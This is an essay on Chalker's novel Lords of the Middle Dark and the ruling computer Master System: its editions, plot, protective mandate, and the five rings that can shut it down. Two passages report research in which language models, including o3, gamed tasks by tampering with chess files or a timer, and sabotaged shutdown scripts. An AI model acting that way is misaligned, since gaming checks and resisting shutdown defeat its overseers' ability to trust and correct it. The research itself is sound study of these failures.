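# Jack L. Chalker's Lords of the Middle Dark and its ruling computer, Master System

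## The author, the book and its plot

*Lords of the Middle Dark* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Jack L. Chalker. Del Rey, an imprint of Ballantine Books, published it as a paperback in 1986. It is the first of four novels in the series The Rings of the Master. The series is named for Master System, a self-aware computer that rules Earth and many colony worlds. Its builders ordered it to keep humanity from destroying itself, so it shipped most people off the planet and held the rest in pre-industrial cultures. Five gold rings containing microchips can return control of the computer to humans or shut it down. In the first novel, a handful of fugitives learn that the rings exist and find one another. The other three novels cover the hunt for the rings.

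Chalker (1944–2005) taught history and geography in Baltimore's public schools from 1966 to 1978, then left to write full time. He had been active in science fiction fandom since his teens, when he started an amateur magazine called *Mirage*, and he later ran a small press of the same name. His first novel, *A Jungle of Stars*, came out in 1976, and he remains best known for the Well World books, which began a year later with *Midnight at the Well of Souls*. He wrote more than sixty books, most of them in long series, and in nearly all of them characters end up with a different body, sex or species, or with a mind that someone else has edited. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Chalker, Jack L* describes his usual plot as a game in which ordinary mortals are recruited, transformed and sent, usually naked, to the heart of a labyrinth where minor gods await them. In remarks quoted in the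 biographical entry *Chalker, Jack L. 1944-2005 (Jack Laurence Chalker)*, he called himself a trained historian who cared less about new technology than about its effects on people, and said that his works "strongly attack authoritarianism, elitism, and dogmatic ideas". He was speaking of his fiction in general, but the description fits *Lords of the Middle Dark*, in which a historian goes on the run from a computer.

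### Editions and dates

The copyright page of the Del Rey paperback reads "First Edition: June 1986", as transcribed in Author Wars' *Lords of the Middle Dark* entry. The book had 357 pages and cost $3.50. Darrell K. Sweet painted its cover and those of the other three volumes.

Goodreads' *Lords of the Middle Dark* page and PaperBackSwap's *Book Reviews of Lords of the Middle Dark* both give the booksellers' date of 12 May 1986, while BookWyrm's *Lords of the Middle Dark* entry gives 28 August. The May date is probably not a mistake, since copies seem to have gone on sale a few weeks before the printed date. The index of Locus, the trade magazine of the science fiction field, lists the novel under June 1986 with May in brackets, and it gives a bracketed month just before the official one for nearly all of Chalker's American paperbacks. Nothing similar explains the August date, and the copyright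 page is the better authority in any case.

The book sold well enough for Del Rey to keep printing it. A second Author Wars entry describes a 1988 copy marked as the eighth printing and priced at $3.95. New English Library published the first British edition, a paperback, in July 1988, and Severn House followed in May 1989 with the first hardback anywhere, according to Locus. An audiobook seems to have existed by April 2012, when a Goodreads review commented on the narrator, Jamie Du Pont MacKenzie. Orion, a British publisher in the Hachette group, released an ebook on 23 April 2013, according to Hachette UK's page for the novel.

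The first sequel, *Pirates of the Thunder*, appeared in March 1987. *Warriors of the Storm* followed in August 1987, the first-edition date on the copyright page transcribed in Author Wars' entry for the book. The last, *Masks of the Martyrs*, appeared in February 1988. The series' four novels, about 1,340 pages in all, came out within twenty months. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists five novels by Chalker for 1987, three of which belong to other series. One Goodreads reader, who bought each volume as it came out, remembers the publisher promising five books and believes that Chalker dropped the last one. The reader cites no evidence, though five books would have suited a series about five rings.

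### The story

Critics have written little about the first novel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the series but does not discuss it, and the long bibliography in *Chalker, Jack L. 1944-2005 (Jack Laurence Chalker)* includes two reviews of the second volume and none of the first. Apart from the novels themselves, the sources for their plots are publishers' blurbs and readers' posts, chiefly the 67 reviews on Goodreads. Readers agree on the main plot but differ on some details, and for a few episodes the only account is one reader's recollection.

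The book has two plots, which meet only near the end. The first follows Hawks, a Native American historian from one of the Plains nations. One reader places the action about a thousand years from now, when hardly anybody on Earth knows that Master System exists. Hawks knows because he is an administrator, one of the small class of people who run Earth's regions on the computer's behalf. Administrators work among advanced machines for most of the year, but they must spend two months at home, living as their people do, so that they do not lose touch with them.

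Hawks is on one of these stays when he finds the body of a renegade. Curious, he searches the renegade's belongings and learns about the rings. (Another reader instead remembers the renegade dying while trying to bring Hawks the information.) Master System kills people for knowing about the rings, so Hawks runs.

Readers on Goodreads describe a long chase. Hawks travels with two women who become his wives, one a capable hunter and the other a mute woman he rescues from slavery. Two trackers follow them: Raven, of the Crow nation, and a Caribbean woman whom one reader calls regal and psychotic. Both take orders from the administrators' security council, so humans do much of Master System's policing.

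The party also has trouble with the mindprinter, a device that can read a person's mind and write knowledge, skills or a personality into it. After it gives Hawks and his wives wilderness training, they feel so at home in the woods that they nearly abandon the quest. Later, an enemy gives all three the minds of apes for a while. One reader found these episodes wearying because it is hard to care about a character whom anyone can rewrite.

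According to the publisher's synopsis on Worlds Without End's *Pirates of the Thunder* page, an ambitious man named Lazlo Chen wants the five rings for himself and asks Hawks to help him find them. Hawks refuses, which ends the flight and gets him sent to Melchior. The synopsis calls Melchior a prison planet, but readers of the first novel describe an asteroid, part prison and part laboratory, where scientists experiment on the inmates.

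The second plot follows Song Ching, a brilliant seventeen-year-old Chinese girl from a powerful family. Her father wants to breed a line of geniuses and plans to have her mind rewritten to make her an obedient wife and mother, but she has the technical skill to fight back. According to a Goodreads reviewer, she first shuts off her emotions with chemicals, then uses a mindprinter to take on the personality of a boy prisoner, and escapes by impersonating him. The disguise works so well that for a time she believes it herself. On the way she gains as allies twin sisters who are good at getting out of locked places. Then a brutal captor abuses her until the borrowed personality breaks down.

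Scientists at Melchior finish what her father began, altering her body and mind so that she will want to bear children, which is very close to the future she had fled. A booby-trapped mindprinter also blinds her. Her name becomes China Nightingale, according to one reader because the computers understand English but not Mandarin. Yet she also comes out of it as the group's best expert on starships, and she can join her mind to a ship's computer and be the ship for as long as the link lasts.

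That ability matters because the only way off the asteroid is by ship. Hawks, China and the twins join other prisoners, including a pilot, a killer and a man with a plan, and the two trackers also end up on their side. They break out and board a ship whose computer thinks for itself, is friendly and agrees to help them. With the computer as their ally, they set out against Master System and vow to return to Earth one day. According to the synopsis of the second novel, the escape seemed almost too easy, and Hawks guesses that Chen arranged it, presumably so that the fugitives would look for the rings after all.

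### The title

Only one reader on Goodreads explains the title. Each area of Earth has its own ruler, a Lord of the Middle Dark, and the reader describes the rank as "middle management". On this reading, the lords are the most senior administrators, who take orders from Master System and govern a population that has never heard of it. The reader does not explain "dark". It may refer to the ignorance in which the lords keep everyone below them, or to the limits of their own knowledge, since they know that the machine rules but not everything that it hides.

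The title may refer to the human collaborators rather than the computer. If so, it also covers much of the cast. Hawks is a minor member of the class that the lords lead, and Song Ching is the daughter of one of its prominent families. Both learn what Master System is hiding because their position gives them access to things that ordinary people never see.

### Did the machines rebel?

The blurb for *Lords of the Middle Dark*, which appears on both Goodreads and LibraryThing, would lead readers to expect a robot uprising. It begins "Long ago, the machines had rebelled" and says that they wiped out most of humanity and exiled the survivors to scattered reservations.

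Readers who retell the background in any detail give a different account. In the fullest version on Goodreads, two superpowers are heading for a war that could destroy the world, so a group of scientists builds Master System and gives it a mandate to take control and keep humanity from destroying itself. "It did", the reviewer writes, but not in a way anyone had foreseen. A second reviewer gives much the same account, beginning in the Cold War with scientists who connect their computer to the defence network. This is presumably the prologue that puzzled a third reader because it seemed unrelated to the rest of the novel. A reader on LibraryThing also says the machine has to protect people "even from ourselves".

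The two versions also differ on what happened to humanity. According to the blurb, most people died, but the readers say Master System moved billions of people to other planets and altered their bodies to suit the new conditions.

A few readers describe the events as a takeover. One writes that the computer "decides it knows what's best for humanity" and enslaves it. These one-line summaries do not contradict the longer accounts, since a machine ordered to take control would look much the same to the people under it. The reviewers who go into the history agree that Master System's builders gave it its task.

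A longer version of the blurb, which a member copied out for PaperBackSwap and which also appears on SFBookcase's *Lords of the Middle Dark* page, opens with "Long ago, legend had it, the machines rebelled". The phrase "legend had it" makes the rebellion something that people in the story believe, and their beliefs about the distant past are likely to be wrong because their ruler suppresses history. The shorter blurb, which may have been cut down from this version, omits the phrase and presents the rebellion as fact.

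Later copywriters dropped the uprising. Hachette UK's page for the ebook describes a product of human intelligence that has far outgrown its makers, but leaves open how the machine came to power. It also introduces Hawks as "an American", which is true but leaves out a lot about him. The anonymous summary on BookWyrm, in which machines have enslaved humanity "in a misguided effort to preserve the human race", comes closest to what readers report.

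In readers' accounts of the plot, Master System has done as it was told for centuries, and the fault lies either in the order its builders gave or in how the machine interpreted it. If the machines had rebelled, the builders' mistake would have been to make something that could disobey them.

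## How Master System carries out its order to protect humanity

### What the builders asked for

Readers describe the builders' order to Master System differently. Gavin, a Goodreads reviewer, writes that the scientists told the machine to take control as well as to protect humanity. Phil, who reread the novel in 2022, mentions only the order to protect humanity.

If Master System's builders told it to "take control", it obeys them every time it puts down a rebellion. Otherwise, it chose ruling as its own method of protecting humanity, and one can ask whether that method was necessary. Its link to the defence network probably gave it the means to take over either way.

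Neither version of the order covers how the survivors should live. As far as readers report, the builders did not tell the machine to leave people on Earth or in their own bodies, or to ask them before moving or altering them. They also set no end date for the emergency. They were presumably thinking about the war they faced, and by the time of the novel Master System has ruled for more than nine hundred years.

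### Shipping people out and remaking them

Master System's largest measure was the resettlement, which, in Phil's account, began with robot scouts searching for suitable worlds. Moving people off Earth protects them because a war there cannot kill those who live elsewhere.

Orion Books, in its description of the second novel, calls the ships that took whole unwilling populations to the colonies "the slave ships of their time". There were hundreds of them, each up to fourteen kilometres long. When the fugitives reach them, the ships have been shut down and circling Jupiter for nearly a millennium, so Master System must have finished moving people early in its rule. If 500 ships moved five billion people, roughly the world's population when Chalker was writing, each ship had to carry ten million, over one or more trips.

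The new worlds did not suit unmodified humans, and fully terraforming them (rebuilding them to resemble Earth) would have taken centuries. According to Phil's Goodreads review of *Pirates of the Thunder*, Master System found it easier to terraform the planets only in part and alter the settlers' bodies to cope with the remaining differences.

Master System did this with the transmuter. Harold Ogle, another reviewer of the second novel, explains that the device takes an object apart down to its molecules, records every detail, and rebuilds the object at another place or time, with changes if the operator wants them. It can therefore move things, manufacture them and redesign people. It needs a very rare ore. It can make inanimate objects without limit but can process a living creature only once, so a settler who received gills would keep them for life. Ogle finds this limit artificial because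 Chalker never explains why living things are different.

The limit made the resettlement permanent for the people who went through it. But as readers describe the rule, it applies to individuals, so it would not cover a settler's child, who had never been through a transmuter. If that is right, the colonists' descendants have kept their new shapes for nine centuries mainly because Master System controls the transmuters and has no reason to change anyone back.

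Ogle also reports that Master System deliberately made some of the new environments wholly different from Earth so that their peoples would find it harder to coordinate against it. Phil says that some peoples have changed fairly little, while others are hardly recognisable as human. People who cannot breathe the same air are harder to unite, and perhaps harder still if they no longer see one another as the same kind of creature.

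This measure only partly works. Pirates called freebooters operate outside the colonies, and Storm Bookwyrm, a reader who reviewed the first two novels, describes one of their ships. Its crew includes a lizard-like woman, a lion-like woman and a dwarf, who seem to get along perfectly well. Most of the colonial peoples may fail to unite simply because they never meet.

In Storm Bookwyrm's account, someone has altered the women of the dwarf's home world so that they cannot refuse a man, and their only defence is to camouflage themselves and stand still. If Master System designed them, as it designed the other colonial peoples, it made a population that will never die out for lack of children, and neither reported version of the order would count against doing so. Master System is not to blame for every such alteration, since human scientists on Melchior did something very similar to Song Ching.

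### How many people and how many worlds

Readers disagree about how much of humanity Master System removed from Earth, and none of them quotes a figure from Chalker's text. One reader, Phil, puts Earth's remaining population at around 500 thousand. A Goodreads review from October 2021 says Master System sent half of humanity to the stars and kept the other half.

The half-and-half version is very unlikely. Half of the 1980s population would be about two and a half billion people, and farmers with Han-dynasty tools could not feed that many. The whole world held only about one billion people in 1800, when industry was just getting started. This version also contradicts Gavin, who writes that most people left.

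But 500 thousand looks too low. Phil lists a restored Han China and a feudal Europe among the reservations, and the real Han empire counted nearly 60 million subjects in its census of 2 AD. Half a million people spread over the whole planet could hardly make up an empire with provinces and powerful families. Phil may have dropped three zeros, since 500 million, about the world's population in 1500, would fit much better. That is a guess, and the readers' accounts support only the broader claim that billions left and a small minority stayed.

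Phil puts the number of colonized planets at more than 400, and Ogle puts it at a thousand. Phil's number is probably better because it is more specific, and Ogle's phrase, that the machine redesigned humans "a thousand times for a thousand different biospheres", sounds like a figure of speech. If five billion people went, each colony had about 12 million founders by Phil's count, or 5 million by Ogle's.

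### The reservations on Earth

The people who stayed on Earth lost their technology and their history. According to Phil, Master System wiped their minds and built new ones, then had them live as people had in earlier periods: the Plains nations in North America, feudalism in Europe, and the Han dynasty in China. Cover copy on SFBookcase describes them as living "according to their ancient cultures", but in Phil's account the first generation on the reservations would have believed in traditions that Master System had implanted, which later generations then inherited.

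Master System aims to keep weapons out of reach by blocking everything that leads to them. People armed with bows can still fight wars without being able to wipe out the species. Orion Books says that all understanding of Master System was lost and that the machine ruthlessly suppressed any attempt to recover it, which would cover most of science. Storm Bookwyrm writes that an ordinary person on Earth would take the computer's devices for sorcery.

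Gavin says Master System picks the brightest people from each region as its administrators. This gives it able staff and presumably also removes from each reservation the people most likely to reinvent technologies such as gunpowder.

The mindprinter, which does the training, can write fluent Latin into someone's head in a second or two, according to Storm Bookwyrm, and superiors can use it to take a complete readout of a suspected administrator's mind and examine it. When administrators visit home each year, the machine adjusts their personalities so that they can settle back into life without electricity. The visits may also keep the administrators from becoming a separate people with their own interests, though no reader makes that point.

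This arrangement has an obvious weakness, because Master System has to tell some humans that it exists in order to govern through them, and it chooses the cleverest people for that role.

Master System sends hunter robots after people who turn against it. Storm Bookwyrm says that each killer robot is loaded with the fugitive's own personality and memories, so it thinks like the fugitive and can guess where they will hide. To build one, Master System needs a recording of the person's mind, which the mindprinter makes. The method should therefore work best against administrators, who are also the people Master System most needs to catch. Putting such a copy in a weapon seems risky, because a copy good enough to predict a rebel must also contain the rebel's reasons for rebelling.

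### What scattering achieves

A small calculation shows how well the colonies serve the protective order. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the novels. Suppose that over some long period each world has a probability *p* of destroying itself, and that events on one world have no effect on any other. The probability that all *n* worlds perish is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

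P(all perish) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5, a single world has an even chance of extinction. The chance that nobody survives on any world is about 0.001 for ten worlds and about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, effectively zero, for 400.

Scattering humanity does not reduce the expected number of deaths. Each world still has an even chance of destroying itself, so on average 200 of the 400 will do so. If the worlds are equally populated, half of humanity dies, the same expected toll as with everyone on one planet. The policy would be useless on its own to a machine told to save as many people as possible, but nearly perfect for one told only to keep humanity in existence. Neither goal accounts for what the settlers lost when Master System shipped them out and altered them.

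The formula depends on the worlds being independent, and under Master System they are not. One computer governs all of them. If it breaks down, or reaches some disastrous conclusion about what protection requires, every colony suffers at once. Let *q* be the probability of a failure of that kind, one that kills everybody. The total risk becomes:

P(all perish) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

With *q* = 0.01, the risk is about 0.011 for ten worlds and 0.01 for 400, and adding more colonies cannot lower it below 0.01. After the first dozen or so worlds, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the protector.

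The calculation also raises a doubt about the rest of the programme. Even if each world had a 90 per cent chance of destroying itself, the probability of losing all 400 independently would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so it is hard to see what the species gains from keeping people ignorant and hunting down historians. The best answer is probably that free worlds would build starships and could then attack one another, so their fates would no longer be independent. On this view, Master System has to suppress every world to keep its colonies separate, although it still links them all itself.

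### Misread or obeyed

Some summaries of the novel, including BookWyrm's, imply that Master System misunderstood its order. The argument for this is that any sensible person would have known what the scientists meant. They were afraid of losing the world they lived in, and would not have wanted humanity saved by abolishing that world. Master System is far more intelligent than its makers, so it should have understood this too.

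Master System very likely knew what people wanted. It can read minds, and it has had mindprinters for centuries, even if it lacked them at the start, so it could have checked at any time. A better explanation for its actions than ignorance is that its order gives it no reason to care. A reader on LibraryThing compares it to Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity, except that this one "had to protect us". "Had to" suggests a machine under orders, and most of its measures fit that description. Shipping people out, taking away their weapons and keeping the colonies apart all reduce the risk of extinction, the danger its builders named.

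The charge of misreading is more convincing for the transmuter. To protect humanity, Master System needs a definition of it. If humanity is a biological species, Master System has replaced most of it with several hundred others, and has arguably caused the destruction it was supposed to prevent. Gavin writes that it redesigned people's bodies "while keeping their minds mostly human", which suggests that it counts as human whatever thinks like a human. But it also edits minds, so its definition must be loose enough to allow both kinds of change, and the scientists probably would not have accepted one so loose.

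The builders' omissions explain more of Master System's treatment of people than its own mistakes do. If it had used the strictest biological definition of humanity, it would not have altered the colonists' bodies, for example by giving them gills. But it could still have forced billions of people onto whatever Earthlike planets it found or made, and kept them there in ignorance forever.

### Two earlier protectors

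The idea of machines that protect people by controlling them was already old when Chalker used it. In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge makes discoveries that lead to a ruinous war on his planet, then builds robots called humanoids to prevent another. Their directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They carry it out by forbidding anything that might hurt someone, including driving a car and using sharp tools, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Sledge cannot stop them because he designed the system to resist human tampering.

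Sledge's order is fuller than the one in Chalker's novel because it mentions service and obedience and covers each person as well as the species. The results are just as bad, but in nearly the opposite way. The humanoids would never ship anyone to a dangerous planet or kill a man for what he knew, and their subjects live in comfort with nothing to do. Master System lets its subjects hunt, fight and die young, as long as enough of them remain. Williamson's story suggests that adding a clause or two about individual welfare would not have been enough to fix the order Chalker's scientists gave.

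D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is closer to Chalker's prologue. The American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine will not start a war out of fear or anger, and seals it off so that nobody can interfere. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until it is restored. They then rule the world together, which ends war between the superpowers.

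Colossus keeps the peace by threatening its subjects with missiles, but everyone still lives on one planet, so a single bad decision could wipe out the species. Master System scatters people across many worlds so that no one war can reach them all, and it can then be careless with individual worlds without risking the whole species. Sledge and the builders of Colossus also made their machines impossible to interfere with, but Chalker's scientists left five rings that can override Master System.

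Researchers now study a small version of the same problem in real software, called specification gaming or reward hacking, in which a system achieves the stated goal but not the intended one. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Some of them, including DeepSeek's R1, tried to tamper with the game's files instead of outplaying the engine. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 the task of making a program run faster, o3 rewrote the timer so that it would always show a fast result. After o3 had cheated on a task, METR also asked it ten times whether it had acted as the user intended, and it answered no all ten times (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The model could identify what the user wanted and had cheated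 anyway, which is closer to a Master System that obeys too narrow an order than to one that misunderstands it.

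## The five rings and the end of the series

### What the rings are

Gavin calls the five rings a fail-safe that was part of the system, so the scientists who built Master System presumably made them too. Storm Bookwyrm writes that they contain the "kill-commands" for the computer.

Reviewers differ on what those commands do. Gavin writes that they shut Master System down, while Phil writes that people who join the rings and use them together can control it. Both may be right, since anyone who controls a computer can presumably order it to stop. But someone who controlled Master System could also keep it running and rule through it. Lazlo Chen, who wants the rings for himself, presumably wants that control.

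The rings work in only one place. According to Hachette's *Masks of the Martyrs* page, the original computer interface is somewhere on Earth, so the fugitives must carry the other four rings back to the planet they fled. In a 2019 question-and-answer post about a half-remembered book, *story identification*, a fan describes a "secret back door" that opens when someone uses the five rings "in a specific pattern in a particular place".

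Hachette warns that when the fugitives use the rings, "one misstep would destroy them all". That could mean that the interface kills anyone who makes a mistake, or only that a failed attempt would leave the fugitives at Master System's mercy.

### Why Master System has not destroyed them

Shutting down Master System takes all five rings, so it could have made itself permanently safe by melting one. It had the opportunity, because it hid the rings on the colony worlds, according to Gavin's review of the third novel.

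No reader explains why Master System kept the rings, and the publishers' copy mentions only that they were hidden and forgotten. Most likely, its programming forbids it to destroy them. Its behaviour late in the series supports this. Phil writes that Master System knows the thieves are coming and puts the inhabitants of one ring's world on high alert. Even after losing two rings, it keeps guarding the other three, though it would have little reason to wait if it were free to destroy one.

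Such a rule would have to protect only the rings, not anyone's chance of using them, since Master System is evidently allowed to scatter the rings across space and kill people for knowing they exist.

Alternatively, Master System may have its own reason to keep the rings, since they are the only known remedy if it breaks down. A computer that took the protective order seriously would want that remedy to exist. But this is hard to square with Master System killing people who learn about the rings, because a remedy is useless if nobody alive knows about it.

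A rule in Master System's programming therefore best explains why the rings survive, but this is an inference. Chalker also needed them to survive because the plot of the series depends on them.

Researchers still find it hard to build a system that leaves its own off switch alone. Even a system with no fear of death may disable the switch, because being shut down usually means not reaching its goal. Rewarding the system for being switched off may only give it a reason to bring that about. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish, even when the instructions told them to allow the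 shutdown. Changing the wording of the instructions changed how often this happened.

Like these models, Master System works against its own shutdown. The models tampered with the switch, whereas Master System, as far as readers report, leaves the rings intact and acts against the people who might use them, by making them forget, moving them away or killing them. If its builders did forbid it to destroy the rings, they guarded against the kind of sabotage that Palisade observed but overlooked these other methods. Palisade's researchers also knew where their switch was and could have shut the models down at any time, while Chalker's characters need four novels to find the rings and learn how they work.

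### The price of needing all five

Dividing the key into five parts makes it hard for one ambitious person to seize the machine. It also makes the key easy to lose. Suppose that each ring has a probability *s* of surviving the nine centuries since the builders' time, and that the fate of one ring does not affect the others. Then:

P(all five survive) = *s*⁵

If *s* is 0.9, an invented figure, the chance that humans still have a usable key is about 0.59. If *s* is 0.5, the chance is about 0.03. Losing even one ring at the bottom of an ocean would make shutdown impossible unless somebody could make a replacement.

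The builders could have made any three of the five rings sufficient, using the method for dividing a secret that Adi Shamir described in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). With *s* at 0.9, the chance that at least three rings survive is about 0.99. But a would-be tyrant would also need only three. If the tyrant had a one-in-ten chance of getting each ring, the chance of seizing command would be 1 in 100,000 if all five were necessary and about 1 in 117 if three were enough. Requiring all five makes sense if the builders feared a usurper more than losing a ring, though they may not have expected their own computer to hide the rings.

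### The hunt

The fugitives take one of the old colony ships, rename it *Thunder* and turn pirate. They spend most of *Pirates of the Thunder* finding allies, a base and ore for the transmuters. One ring is on Earth, and according to Phil they already know who has it. They still have to identify the colony worlds that hold the other four.

The fugitives take no ring in the second novel. Near the end, they send down a shapechanging creature made by a scientist on Melchior. The creature, which the later books call Vulture, can eat a person and copy the victim's body and mind so exactly that it passes a mind scan. It reaches the first ring's world but reports that it can't get the ring, so, according to Storm Bookwyrm, the fugitives decide to turn the twin sisters into natives of the planet.

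The transmuter works only once on each person, so the twins can never change back, and each new world needs a new team. By the fourth novel, according to a reader on Goodreads' *Masks of the Martyrs* page, the fugitives are running out of people who have not yet been through the machine. Whether or not Master System planned it, its alterations to the colonists protect the rings better than a vault would, because thieves who change their bodies to reach a ring can't change back.

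*Warriors of the Storm* covers two thefts. The people of Janipur look something like cattle, walk on all fours and can stand upright briefly. They practise a simplified form of Hinduism. The fugitives get the ring and then have to fight a battle in space.

The second world, Matriyeh, has only hunter-gatherer technology. Its people are mostly female in form, but the leader of each tribe becomes male and controls up to a hundred followers with pheromones. Phil writes that the pheromones also work on the transformed thieves, so their new bodies get them into the tribe but make them want to obey its leader. Another reader mentions that satellites surround the planet. They make it a poor hiding place, because hunter-gatherers alone would not need an orbital guard.

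Readers report that the fugitives begin the fourth book, *Masks of the Martyrs*, with two of the five rings and are in the middle of stealing another. The short cover copy implies that they already have all five. The longer version on Hachette's page opens with "Even before" they had collected all five, and whoever shortened it seems to have cut those two words. The two remaining colony rings are on watery worlds. Vulture is missing on one of them, Chanchuk, when the book begins. One reader remembers otter-people and Buddhist walrus-people, who presumably live on these planets. The last ring is on Earth, and its owner, whom another reader calls "a real jerk", may well be Chen.

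The fugitives may have had help. In the cover copy of the second novel, Hawks senses "another, greater power" than Chen behind the escape from Melchior. In the third, someone unknown seems to be assisting Vulture. Storm Bookwyrm reports that Arnold Nagy, Melchior's former security chief, joins the crew while secretly working for some kind of conspiracy. Reviewers do not reveal who is behind this. But if a hidden ally is helping the fugitives, the thefts are weaker evidence of how well Master System guards its rings, and five successes in a row are easier to believe.

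### The carol

Once the fugitives had all the rings, they would still have to work out how to use them. Hachette calls this a riddle that seems to have no solution, and presents Hawks, the historian, as the person with the knowledge to solve it. The answer lies in the English Christmas carol "The Twelve Days of Christmas", in which the singer's gift on the fifth day is five gold rings.

"The Twelve Days of Christmas" comes up about twenty pages before the end of the book. A Goodreads reader complains that page 320 has two calling birds instead of two turtle doves, admits that the book soon corrects the mistake, and copies out the first five verses. In *story identification*, someone who had forgotten the author and title remembered the song and recalled people using twelve rings "in a specific order". The fan who answered said there were five rings and described a pattern rather than an order.

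Neither of them explains how the song becomes a code. The most natural reading is that each ring stands for one of the first five gifts, and that the song gives their order. If so, there are five choices for the first ring, four for the second, and so on:

5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120

A random guess at the order of the five rings would have a 1 in 120 chance of being right. The odds are the same if the "pattern" means putting each ring into the right one of five slots. If both the slot and the order mattered, there would be 120 × 120 = 14,400 possibilities.

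A code with 120 combinations is very weak if people can keep guessing, because at one try a minute they would get through all of them in two hours. Nearly all of its strength would come from the penalty for a mistake. Somebody who knew the carol would have perhaps only two orders to consider: the ascending order in which the gifts arrive, from the partridge to the rings, and the descending order in which each verse lists them.

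One Goodreads reader found the code "so moronic" that it spoiled the whole series. An English speaker in the builders' day might well have guessed it, because the number and material of the rings point to a carol that even children knew. Nine centuries later, the carol is known only to historians, because nobody sang it in the periods and places on which Master System modelled the reservations. The builders could hardly have planned that. The code only has to stop the wrong humans, since Master System has no use for it.

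### Who commands afterwards

Readers imply that the rings work, but their reviews are vague about what happens. One was surprised that Master System, supposedly a sentient computer, "didn't communicate with them even once", and found too much philosophising at the end and no sense of triumph. Another wrote that Chalker twice does something like the scene in the film *Monty Python's Life of Brian* in which the suicide squad rushes to the hero's rescue and then pointlessly kills itself. Perhaps some characters sacrifice themselves at the interface, which would suit the title.

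The philosophising seems to be about what should replace Master System. According to PaperBackSwap's copy for the third novel, the rings will "return human destiny to human control", but humans are divided, and some of the people chasing the rings want to rule everyone else. Switching the computer off would stop them from ruling through it, but it would also remove the only thing that has prevented wars between the worlds, and hundreds of altered peoples who have never met would have to learn to live with one another. Keeping the computer running would avoid that danger but give enormous power to whoever commands it.

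A Goodreads reader who finished the series in February 2013 thought Chalker never decides whether humans or computers should be in charge. After all the soul-searching on that question, the reader found "only a hint that the original goal was a symbiosis rather than a takeover". A symbiosis here would be a partnership in which humans and the computer depend on each other.

Several details in the earlier books would fit such a hint. Star Eagle, the computer that runs the *Thunder*, works with the fugitives as a member of the crew, and China can merge her mind with a ship's computer and separate from it again. Harold Ogle mentions that the characters find a bridge on the *Thunder* built for people and wonder why it is there. A ship that flew itself would not need one unless its designers had expected humans to share the work. The rings also suit a partnership better if they give command of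 Master System than if they only shut it down.

But Gavin reports an order to take control, which would be an odd instruction to give a partner. The builders may have meant the takeover to be temporary, with the rings as the way to end it, but no reader reports that.

Even if the 2013 reader is right about the builders' intentions, that doesn't settle who should be in command. A partnership needs somebody to represent the human side, and five rings on one person's hand would make that person the partner. The builders' wishes are also a weak guide to what people should do nine hundred years later, when most of humanity lives on worlds the builders never saw. A small crew of pirates makes the decision for the colonists, who have the most to gain or lose from it.

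## What critics and readers have said

### The critics

At least three magazines reviewed *Lords of the Middle Dark* in 1986, the year it came out. Author Wars lists reviews by James T. Crawford in the September *Fantasy Review*, Don D'Ammassa in the October *Science Fiction Chronicle*, and John C. Bunnell in the November *Dragon*, a role-playing game magazine. The entries do not include the reviewers' opinions.

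The fullest professional judgement, by John Clute in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, covers Chalker's work as a whole. Clute credits him with considerable flair and an ear for people's secret dreams of freedom, but charges him with "compulsively repetitive overproduction". He thinks *Dancers in the Afterglow* (1978), about forced transformation on a conquered colony planet, already contains nearly everything Chalker wrote over the next decade. He predicts that Chalker's first thoughts will last and his second thoughts will fade. Clute does not say where The Rings of the Master belongs, but a series from 1986 about forced transformation on colony planets would presumably count as a second thought.

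This series only partly fits the plot that Clute considers typical of Chalker, in which transformed mortals cross a game-like world to reach minor gods. Chen does try to recruit Hawks, and the colony worlds are a bit like squares on a board, each with its own rules. But the first novel is mostly a chase and a prison break, and the quest has barely begun by the end of the book. Clute also says the gods may reward the players with the bodies they have always secretly wanted. No reader of this series reports such a reward, and Song Ching gets nearly the opposite, so Chalker seems to have kept his usual game but removed the wish-fulfilment.

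Chalker's own records support the charge of overproduction. Lysator's *Chalker, Jack L.*, a Swedish student computer club's collection of posts from the early discussion network Usenet, includes a bibliography he compiled in 1987 with his manuscript delivery dates. He delivered *Lords of the Middle Dark* on 15 July 1985 and the final volume, *Masks of the Martyrs*, on 24 February 1987. He also delivered the two middle volumes and three novels for other series between those dates, for a total of seven books in just over nineteen months. *Warriors of the Storm* followed *Pirates of the Thunder* by 59 days. In January 1988, Richard H. E. Smith II posted that he recalled Chalker saying he never reread or rewrote a first draft. That can't be entirely right, because the bibliography mentions slight rewriting for a one-volume edition of an earlier series, but his delivery schedule left little time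 for second drafts.

The Lysator page also has a fan's checklist of eleven stock devices in Chalker's fiction, reposted in August 1988. The Rings of the Master uses nine of them, including sex changes, body swapping, parodies of Earth cultures and "pregnancy compulsion". The compiler wrote that it did not have the other two, intelligent microorganisms and humans in alien suits, "yet". Soul Rider is the only other series on the list that uses as many. Because the list is based on Chalker's habits, his books will naturally match it, but the overlap helps explain why Brian Clapper complained in January 1988 that he had essentially already read each new Chalker novel.

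Some readers liked the series despite its repetition. Laurence Brothers, who thought Chalker something of a hack and had not much liked the first novel, wrote in April 1987 that the second, *Pirates of the Thunder*, was very good and had "a real plot". Later readers tend to prefer the first and treat the second as preparation for the thefts.

### What the ratings are worth

On Goodreads, 980 people have rated *Pirates of the Thunder*, giving it an average of about 3.9 stars out of five. Five stars came from 266 of them, four from 373, three from 295, two from 43 and one from 3.

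These figures probably make the series look better liked than it was, because most people who disliked the first novel would not have gone on to the second. For example, a Lithuanian reader who gave up on *Lords of the Middle Dark* in April 2018, and compared its stupidity to that of the film *Battlefield Earth*, is unlikely to be among the 980.

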